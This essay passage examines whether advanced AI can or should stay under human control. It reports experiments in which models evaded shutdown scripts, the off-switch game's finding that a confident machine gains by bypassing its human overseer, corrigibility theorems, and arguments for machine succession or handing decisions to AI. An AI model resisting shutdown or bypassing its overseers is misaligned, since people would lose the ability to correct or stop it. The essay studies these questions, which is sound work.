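4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. So the checker can't exist.

A superintelligence, they add, must be able to run any program at all, so nobody could always predict whether it would do harm.

The theorem is about all programs, so it doesn't settle what people can prove about a program designed to be checkable. If the new program in step 2 gave T one hour and then stopped, anyone could find out whether T finishes in time by running T in isolation for an hour. The theorem also rules out only a perfect checker, one that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a cautious checker that rejects any program it can't verify as harmless. Such a checker would reject some useful programs, and a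 very cautious one might reject nearly all of them.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as ones that schedule trains. But people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they argued that a machine that takes the state of the world as its input can't be restricted enough to verify. Their argument is a reason to expect verification to be very laborious or incomplete, but it isn't part of the theorem.

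Developers might instead verify something smaller than the AI system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends gates and permissions that limit what an agent can do, whether or not it cooperates. A program that blocks payments above a certain amount can be short enough to check completely. A gate is much harder to write for harms that nobody can specify in advance, since an email that persuades an employee to do something disastrous may look like any other email.

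Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and even for programs with just five internal states, they reported about forty that nobody could classify. An online collaboration settled all of these by 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder from 1989 was the busy beaver for that size. This is evidence for both sides, because it shows that people can solve particular cases of an unsolvable problem, but this case took decades and the programs were tiny compared with any modern AI system.

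### The off-switch game

In the 1951 talk in which he worried about machines taking control, Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any task has a reason to prevent this, because it can't finish the task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

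In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Being off is worth 0. Acting at once yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose the human decides wrongly at a rate e, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting then yields

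0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. A robot that thinks the human will be wrong more often than that expects to do better by bypassing her.

The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the human's error rate is below |
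|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | No error rate |

A more capable system will usually have better grounds for confidence, while the people overseeing it will keep making mistakes at much the same rate. The game therefore gives a reason to expect that machines will become harder to correct as they improve, even if their only aim is to do what is best for people. If the robot is right about how likely it and the human each are to be right, bypassing her is better for her on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

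The fixed error rate makes the human a worse judge than she is in the original paper, where she errs mostly when little is at stake. The machine has good reason to wait for the decision of someone who reliably notices disasters, even if she often gets small things wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result with a different model. If the human is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If she isn't, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

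Designers might therefore want to make a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the machine can learn about the human's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

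Another assumption of the game is that the machine aims at the human's good. That aim is already a large part of alignment, so the game can't show that an off switch would protect people from a badly aligned machine. A machine with fixed goals of its own would treat the switch as an obstacle rather than a source of information.

### What makes a machine hard to correct

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for a disposition to accept correction. They wanted a machine that would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

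The obvious way to build a machine that accepts being shut down is to adjust its rewards. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if somebody shuts it down. It gains by blocking the shutdown button. If its makers give it 15 points for being shut down, it gains by pressing the button itself instead of doing the task. If they give it exactly 10, it is indifferent. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve with this approach. But an indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken button or make sure its successor has one.

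*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) counts five criteria rather than four, and proves that no single reward function can satisfy them all across a broad class of problems. The proof applies to machines that maximize one running total of reward, so it doesn't rule out a machine that ranks several goals and puts deference first. *The Law of Stop* cautions that one ranked design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the machine stops. A more obedient purchasing agent wouldn't solve this problem for the hospital, which would still lose all its deliveries if it shut the agent down.

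The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related result in 2024. Under fairly modest assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that expects to do worse will try to get it pressed. *The Law of Stop* concludes from this that patience and an ability to discriminate among options make an agent more useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

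Thorstad thinks such theorems prove less than people suppose. Thornley assumes the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad compares a shutdown request to telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop when somebody asks, either because the request is a warning that something may be badly wrong or because the machine cares about respecting people's wishes.

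This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorems alone show that future machines will resist shutdown. It also relies on the machines caring about human preferences, or at least taking warnings seriously. Thorstad says that those who expect catastrophe need to defend the assumption that machines won't care about them. But a company that promises control can't just assume that they will, so it also needs to defend its position.

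The experiments don't settle whether a more capable system can be controlled. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to shut themselves down.

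Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a shutdown would only have left some math problems unsolved. The results suggest that clear instructions solve most of the problem in ordinary cases, which is encouraging but far from a guarantee. Good results may also mean little if a model has seen the test before. *ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data, so it inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks.

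Corrigibility may also make a system less useful. Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in a game of collecting coins on a grid. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends the game from two moves to five, giving the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's kind of agent is as likely to leave it alone as to press it, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. A business might not want to buy a system that is indifferent to whether it runs long enough to finish its job.

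### Corporations and states

According to *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worries because there are no good examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by… less intelligent things". The lack of examples is suggestive, but the evidence comes from creatures that nobody designed. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that humans would have one key advantage over a superhuman machine, because they get to decide its goals.

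Bowkis replies that people already control states and large corporations, which have superhuman capabilities. No individual could design and build an airliner, but Boeing can, and aviation regulators around the world still grounded its 737 MAX in 2019. They did so only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

As Bowkis acknowledges, people restrain powerful organizations by getting other powerful organizations to act against them, for example through sanctions on a state or European laws for social media companies. So this also wasn't control by less capable individuals. Most people have no direct control over Boeing. Its directors have some, its shareholders have a little, and regulators have a good deal of control over which of its planes may fly. "Humans control corporations" is true if it means that some humans control some of what corporations do, but that is little comfort to people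 living under a government they can't remove.

Corporations also differ from AI systems in ways that make them easier to control. Every corporation has so far depended on people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in court. Corporations also make decisions at human speed, and an investigator can usually reconstruct those decisions from emails and minutes. A superintelligence might have no employees and might reason in ways that nobody could reconstruct. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that more capable systems always escape control, but it is only weak evidence that advanced AI will not escape it.

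Bowkis suggests copying the method by setting equally capable AI systems against each other. In one proposal, two models debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. He admits that people may not be able to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful models. Someone would also have to make sure that the debaters actually opposed each other.

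### Which demands people could meet

Taken together, these arguments bear very differently on different versions of the demand for control:

| Version of the demand | What the arguments imply |
|---|---|
| Humans must direct everything an AI system does | Impossible if the system can do far more than they can respond to, unless they restrict it |
| A test must approve every harmless program and block every harmful one | Incoherent, because no such test can exist |
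| Developers must prove that a particular system is safe before running it | Costly, because they must give up systems that nobody can check |
| An AI system must let people switch it off | Demanding, because it needs either the right goals or external limits that it can't get around |
| An AI system must accept correction and be no less useful for it | Incoherent for some designs and unproven for others |
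| Powerful institutions must restrain AI as they restrain corporations | Costly, because they would need comparably capable AI of their own |
| Nobody may run a system without certainty that humans will control it | In effect, a ban on advanced AI |

None of the arguments shows that people will be unable to switch off the next model or the one after it. A proposed cap on what AI systems can do would keep developers in the range where control is most likely to work. But a developer who intends to go beyond that range can't excuse a failure to control its systems by saying that control is difficult. For anyone who accepts that advanced AI must be controlled, Suleyman's admission that nobody has a reassuring answer on containment is a reason not to build a superintelligence yet.

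## Whether humans ought to keep control

Some people reject the claim that advanced AI must be controlled, either because they think machines would deserve to inherit the Earth or because they think machines would run it better. These people matter to the reversal test because they assert the opposite. But "humans must stay in control" has more than one opposite. Wanting humans to give up power permanently is very different from thinking that they needn't make every decision themselves.

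### Machines as heirs

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". He urged people to prepare for machines to take over from humanity, and not to resist. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession was inevitable:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view of how to run the world.
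2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These premises support only a forecast of succession, since none of them is about whether it would be good. The last one is also doubtful, since the cleverest people don't run most countries. Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming succession. He sees designed minds as a new stage in the history of the universe, and thinks people could take pride in having produced them.

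The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis goes further, writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Elon Musk now uses the same image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Teslo, Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, so the evidence for Page's view is secondhand and comes from an opponent.

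People who reject succession often just assert that humans should keep control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God puts humans in charge of the world. Moore argued that this authority went "not to robots, not to agents". Suleyman's "Humans matter more than AI" is a secular version of the same claim. Neither would persuade Sutton, and Teslo admits she can say little to people who welcome human extinction.

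A better humanist reply is that no one may impose a civilization of machines on eight billion people who haven't agreed to it, even if it would be worth more than the present one. This reply doesn't require ranking humans above machines. A hospital might be a better use of a plot of land than the house on it, but the builders still may not demolish the house with the family inside. The comparison with children also fails here, because children usually succeed parents who chose to have them and don't usually cause their parents' deaths.

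Many people who expect machines to take over don't welcome it. A developer at a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but couldn't see any other outcome. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Such people doubt that humans can keep control, but may still think that they ought to.

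Ball himself detests the idea and thinks the forecast has held up poorly so far. He argued that people who believed it five or ten years ago would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now, had they known how capable today's systems would be. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. The version of the lecture on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), includes a note that the views are his own.

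### If machines made better decisions

The essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes "successionism" from "handoverism". As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, Alexander uses "successionism" for the view that AI should rule even at humanity's expense, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. In "handoverism", people still put their own interests first but conclude that well-aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible. In the most complete of the five versions he describes, which he calls "God", people would first become convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version.

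The main argument for a handover is about saving lives:

1. AI will become demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths and disasters.
2. From then on, people who keep these decisions for themselves will cause avoidable deaths.
3. Nobody should let others die just to keep the power to decide.
4. Therefore, people should hand these decisions over.

Mills attributes this line of thought to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others. Its supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Waymo's figures suggest that the cars may already be safer for some kinds of driving. The argument also weakens the case for a compromise in which AI decides and people keep a veto. Ben Green found that officials who overrule an algorithm often make the decision worse, so a veto can also lead to deaths.

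The argument from trusting AI with cars to trusting it with civilization is much weaker than it looks. A carmaker can compare millions of trips and recall a faulty model, as Waymo did when its cars drove past stopped school buses. Humanity can't hand over control of civilization a million times and count the failures. A long record of good medical decisions would be reassuring, but it would come from a period when people could still take those decisions back, and a machine with bad goals might behave well during that period for this reason. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent enough for Alexander's plan, and Alexander needs an answer before his request to the machine makes sense.

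Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on being able to reverse the decision. Suppose AI could save a million lives a year by running public health on its own. If people keep the power to take the job back, their delays and mistaken vetoes cost 100,000 of those lives. Giving up that power permanently would save 10 million lives over a century. But if the AI then went badly wrong, all 8 billion people might die. On this count, a permanent handover is worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster that people could otherwise have stopped is below

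10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125%, or 1 in 800.

Supporters of a handover can answer that people with power are dangerous too. If the handover also removed a 1% chance that humans would wipe themselves out in a war, the acceptable risk from the AI would rise to 1.125%. Nobody can measure either risk this precisely. Still, nearly all of the 1.125% comes from avoiding the war rather than from the lives saved each year. Better medical decisions are therefore a good reason to delegate medicine on terms that people can revoke, but a poor reason to give up control forever.

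The power to revoke can also fade without anyone giving it up. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary for a "handback" but probably not enough, because the larger risk is that they will atrophy. The hospital that had dismissed its purchasing staff already had this problem. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science within five to twenty years. Voters who couldn't follow what their government was doing would still have the legal right to take back control, but they might not know how to use it.

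Another reply challenges the third premise. A dictator who made excellent decisions would still wrong the people he ruled, because they had no say. Amodei made this comparison in November 2026, according to Castro, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He had said earlier that people would often want "to stay in charge" even where AI makes better decisions.

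The appeal to legitimacy is most convincing where people disagree about aims. Everyone wants fewer car crashes, so it is fairly clear what a better driver is. When a government chooses between lower taxes and more hospital beds, there is no agreed measure by which a machine could choose better. People settle such questions by voting or bargaining, and a machine that settled them alone would be favoring some people's aims over others'.

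But legitimacy doesn't rule out every handover, since voters could approve one. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates, though they seem unlikely to go much further soon. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that Americans don't regard Silicon Valley's AI utopias as desirable. A parliament can take back powers from a central bank, but a permanent handover, even one approved by referendum, would end the self-determination that was supposed to justify it. John Stuart Mill gave much the same reason for refusing to recognize a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The referendum would also bind people who hadn't yet been born.

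### Minds it might be wrong to control

In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm raised what he called a new control problem. He observed that writers on the old control problem tend to assume that more control over AI is always better. But it is wrong for one human to want complete control over another. If an AI system were a person, complete control over it would be wrong too, even if giving up that control were unsafe.

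Nyholm extended this worry to humanoid robots that aren't persons but represent them. A man who enjoys totally dominating a robot built to resemble a woman may not be hurting anybody, but he is still acting out something ugly. Nyholm contrasted such cases with self-control, which many philosophers regard as a virtue. Control over AI might be good without qualification when it is a kind of self-control. For example, a gambler who installs software to block betting sites is mainly controlling himself.

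Martin Vacek replied in 2023 that people don't need complete control over AI, only considerable control. He added that considerable control can be acceptable or even desirable when the one controlled is a human being, especially if that person is vulnerable or relies on another's professional role. For example, parents hold toddlers back from the road, and a surgeon makes decisions for an unconscious patient.

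These examples support Vacek less than they seem to. Parents and surgeons are supposed to act for the benefit of the person they control, whereas people would control AI mainly to protect themselves. Quarantine is a closer comparison. A health authority may confine a traveler who has done nothing wrong because she might infect others. Most people accept this if the danger is real, the confinement is as short as possible, and the authority treats her decently.

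If AI systems were persons, similar limits would presumably apply to them. Nadella's emergency brake would probably be acceptable, at least if pausing a system did it no lasting harm. It would be much harder to defend wiping a system's memory after every experiment, which Pope and Belrose listed among developers' advantages. So Vacek can defend the demand for control, but not every technique people now use to meet it. Nyholm's point about representation hardly applies to software that orders saline for a hospital, because such software doesn't look or act like a person.

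Neither philosopher thinks humans should simply give up control. They disagree about how much control people may have over a machine that is or resembles a person, and someone who says only that advanced AI must be controlled hasn't taken a side. The LessWrong reader who found the idea of a subordinate companion horrible comes closer to rejecting the demand for control altogether.

### The dispute of November 2026

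Mills reported on 25 November 2026 that leading executives at other AI companies were objecting to "a common view inside Anthropic" that people ought to let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

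The rivals had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", repeating Altman's phrase (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said his view of such tasks was mixed, but that giving AI more freedom was "clearly desirable in many cases".

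Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). A Computerworld columnist had made the same charge against Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" a year earlier. Constantin reported that Suleyman now sided with Amodei against the slogans.

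Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting, which "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Its report and Amodei's denial are largely compatible. The headline was about "surrendering human free will", and Amodei rejected that idea. The article underneath was about what some of his employees believed and what he had said over the years about particular decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address those earlier remarks. Some of them fit his distinction between tasks and governing better than others:

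| Decision | Amodei's earlier remark, as Mills reported it | Task or governing? |
|---|---|---|
| Life-critical and safety-critical cases | "we really want to turn it over" (February 2026) | Mostly tasks |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Democracies may eventually need them if adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | Disputed |
| Scientific research | AI systems may lead projects and give orders to humans (November 2024) | Mostly tasks |
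| Distribution of resources | AI systems might reward people as they see fit, perhaps using values derived from humans (2024) | Governing |

The remark about resources is the hardest to reconcile with Amodei's denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. But he was describing one possible future economy, not recommending it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with every other public statement by Amodei that he knew of.

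Amodei's distinction also becomes less clear when one task leads to another. Suppose a city lets AI drive its buses. The AI has better information about the traffic than anybody, so the city also lets it set the timetable. Soon it is choosing which neighborhoods will lose a route. Then it advises the council on how much to spend on buses instead of schools, and the council always takes its advice. Driving the buses was plainly a task, but choosing between neighborhoods settles a political dispute, and the council never voted to give the AI that power.

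These executives publicly agree that humans should govern. They also agree in practice that AI should make many decisions, because they all sell or develop systems that do so. Mowshowitz called the original charge uncharitable for this reason, saying that his own session with Claude's coding tool already gave AI some decision-making power.

Any real disagreement must therefore be about which decisions people should keep. The remarks by Wang and Altman that Mills quoted don't help with this, since they are about "society" and "the future". Amodei was a little more specific, writing that developers may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and that some deployments may have to slow down or stop so that people can adapt to job losses. This does better on Rodney Brooks's test of who would have to do what differently, although "may" doesn't yet commit Anthropic to anything.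 As The Straits Times pointed out, Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September.

### Who denies what

The executives' agreement is weak evidence of what they privately believe. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public just the week before, and Mills reported that some AI leaders feared talk of handing over decisions would feed a growing backlash. An executive who favored a handover would have had good reason not to say so.

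Outside company leadership, some people openly reject human control. Sutton and Davis welcome succession, and Alexander rejects permanent human control if the AI is fully aligned. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of a handover, with a higher share among core staff inside them. Teslo's figures are rough, since she had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks and was relying on conversations. Some prominent researchers, such as Jan Leike, have disavowed the view. But even a much smaller share would matter if it included people who train the most capable systems.

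This makes "humans should direct the future of society, even if a benevolent AI could do it better" a substantive claim. But it is mostly other people who say that the heads of the large AI companies reject it. Musk comes closest to rejecting it himself, since he expects AI to be in charge and describes its spread as a success. Amodei rejects the position his critics attribute to him, so a rival who says that humans must govern isn't contradicting anything Amodei now says in public.

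Almost everyone, including the executives who speak up for human control, denies that humans should make every decision. But none of those executives denies that people should be able to stop a machine that is doing serious harm.

Mowshowitz doubts that opposing a handover in principle is worth much. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, have no better plan, and are "mumbling applause light terms" in the hope that something will turn up. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful, and suggests using AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in charge. According to Mowshowitz, that would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. An executive who speaks up for human agency could still refuse such a cap.

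## What public judgement and technical expertise each contribute

A cap on AI progress would delay new medicines as well as new dangers, and computer science cannot determine whether that is a good trade-off. People who accept it would still need specialists to work out what to cap and to check whether companies were complying. The common-sense framing of control centers on the choice of whether to accept the trade-off, while the technocratic framing centers on checking compliance.

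### Choosing a goal without technical training

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that citizens can debate AI policy without technical expertise, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. People don't need to understand backpropagation, a procedure used to train neural networks, to decide whether the police should use software that predicts crimes. O'Sullivan describes surveillance, workplace automation and even the pursuit of AGI as "value choices".

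This argument is convincing when applied to goals. Facts matter more when people choose how to reach those goals, and sometimes a fact changes what they ask for. Someone who wants a human to approve every decision an AI system makes may change their mind after learning that reviewers tend to approve whatever the system suggests.

Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably push people toward one answer, though. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which included a quiz on what AI can already do. Respondents also gave their views on "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Among high scorers, 71% thought that developers should never build it, or should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe, compared with 45% of low scorers.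 But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried had an advantage. People who worked in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. Even so, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so some of them must have supported both.

### Saying the obvious in public

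A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers at a laboratory each worry that their work could end in disaster, but none will speak up unless confident of the others' support. They could learn that everybody is worried from the results of an anonymous survey, emailed to all ten. But a researcher might still wonder whether her colleagues had read the email, or whether they knew that she had. If all ten sign a statement on the cafeteria wall, she no longer has to wonder. The statement can be bland, provided that people who disagreed with it wouldn't sign.

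In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* quotes its opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The rest of the sentence put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which made it much harder to dismiss the worry as a concern held only by outsiders.

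*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, so it wasn't a truism. Of those who disagreed and gave reasons, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said AI would be under human control, which assumes that control will come about by itself. Many others thought different threats were more urgent.

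The statement therefore passes the reversal test but fails Rodney Brooks's test, because it doesn't specify who would have to do what differently. All three companies kept building more capable systems after their leaders signed it. Common knowledge of a worry makes it easier for people to act together, but they still have to choose an action.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some people think controlling advanced AI requires more political will, not more research. Companies already know how to slow down, submit to audits and test an off switch, and large majorities of the public favor measures like these. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would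 give China an advantage. If they are right that political will is what's missing, another hundred thousand voters who cared about the issue would achieve more than another research paper.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes winning such voters by organizing around everyday concerns, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. This would raise the political importance of AI and create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks. The strategy might reach people like Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". However, voters who organize over jobs may settle for a law that addresses only jobs and leaves the larger risks in place.

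Whether political will is the bottleneck depends on what people want. A company can stop training a model tomorrow without any new discoveries. But nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence and keep it under control, and public demand alone can't change that. Voters could, however, make governments fund research on control and hold back superintelligence until that research succeeds.

### When agreement reaches the details

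Political scientists have known since 1960 that near-unanimous support for a principle may settle very little. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested the common belief that democracy requires almost everyone to agree on its basic principles. They interviewed a random 1% of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

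The interviewers first read out five general statements, including that democracy is the best form of government and that a minority should be free to criticize the majority's decisions. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each one. The interviewers also asked about ten applications of these principles, including whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on spending taxes, whether people should stop a legally elected Communist from becoming mayor, and whether a city should let someone make a speech against churches and religion.

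Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten statements in either town, and on more than half of them opinion was closer to an even split than to unanimity. In Tallahassee, 42% said that the city shouldn't allow a black person to run for mayor. Voters with more education gave more democratic answers, which Prothro and Grigg attributed to a better grasp of what the principles implied. But 75.8% of the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor, and 81.5% in Tallahassee, would have let only taxpayers vote in such a referendum. The two university towns weren't typical of America, but Prothro and Grigg chose them partly because educated voters seemed most likely to agree.

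Agreement about controlling AI could break down even more easily. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then people who pay no taxes should have a vote, so the voters who accepted the principle but denied them a vote were contradicting themselves. "AI must stay under human control" implies nothing so specific. One supporter can insist on outside audits and another can oppose them without either being inconsistent.

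Prothro and Grigg also reported a more encouraging fact. A few months before the survey, a black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor of Tallahassee, and no white residents had tried to obstruct him. They concluded that democracy may depend less on agreed principles than on habits that people follow anyway. Likewise, a laboratory that habitually tests its off switch every month may be safer than one where everybody agrees that control is important.

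*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar problem with the lists of principles many organizations had published, which endorsed things like fairness, privacy and the common good. It argues that a principle is useful for guiding action only if reasonable people could dispute it, and recommends concentrating on tensions between principles, such as the one between using personal data to improve services and respecting people's privacy. In the case of control, a hospital might have to choose between faster treatment and having a doctor check every AI diagnosis. Reasonable people could dispute the principle that patients should wait longer so that a doctor can check, and a hospital that adopted it would have to change its schedule.

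### What pollsters asked

The results of American polls on controlling AI vary with how specific the question is. The AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported used a question close to the bare demand for control. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) covers proof of safety, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* covers specific requirements for control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) report on questions that set safety against speed.

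| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | How important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Demand Progress | 2,000 adults, October 2025 | Whether companies must "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" | 76% yes, 12% no |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agreed |
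| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Whether companies should wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% agreed |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Which of several positions on developing superhuman AI they held | 64% chose "never" or "only once it is safe and controllable" |
| Quinnipiac | Adults, September 2026 | Whether to require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
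| Quinnipiac | The same adults | Which of four options on pace came closest to their view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The AI Policy Institute's results look like the opposite of Prothro and Grigg's. An off switch would cost a company little, while waiting to build smarter-than-human AI could cost it a lot, yet support differed by only four points. Voters may want the stronger measure, but the Institute, an advocacy group, asked them to agree or disagree with statements, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. When Bryson Gillette offered a choice of positions, support for a similar demand was 18 points lower.

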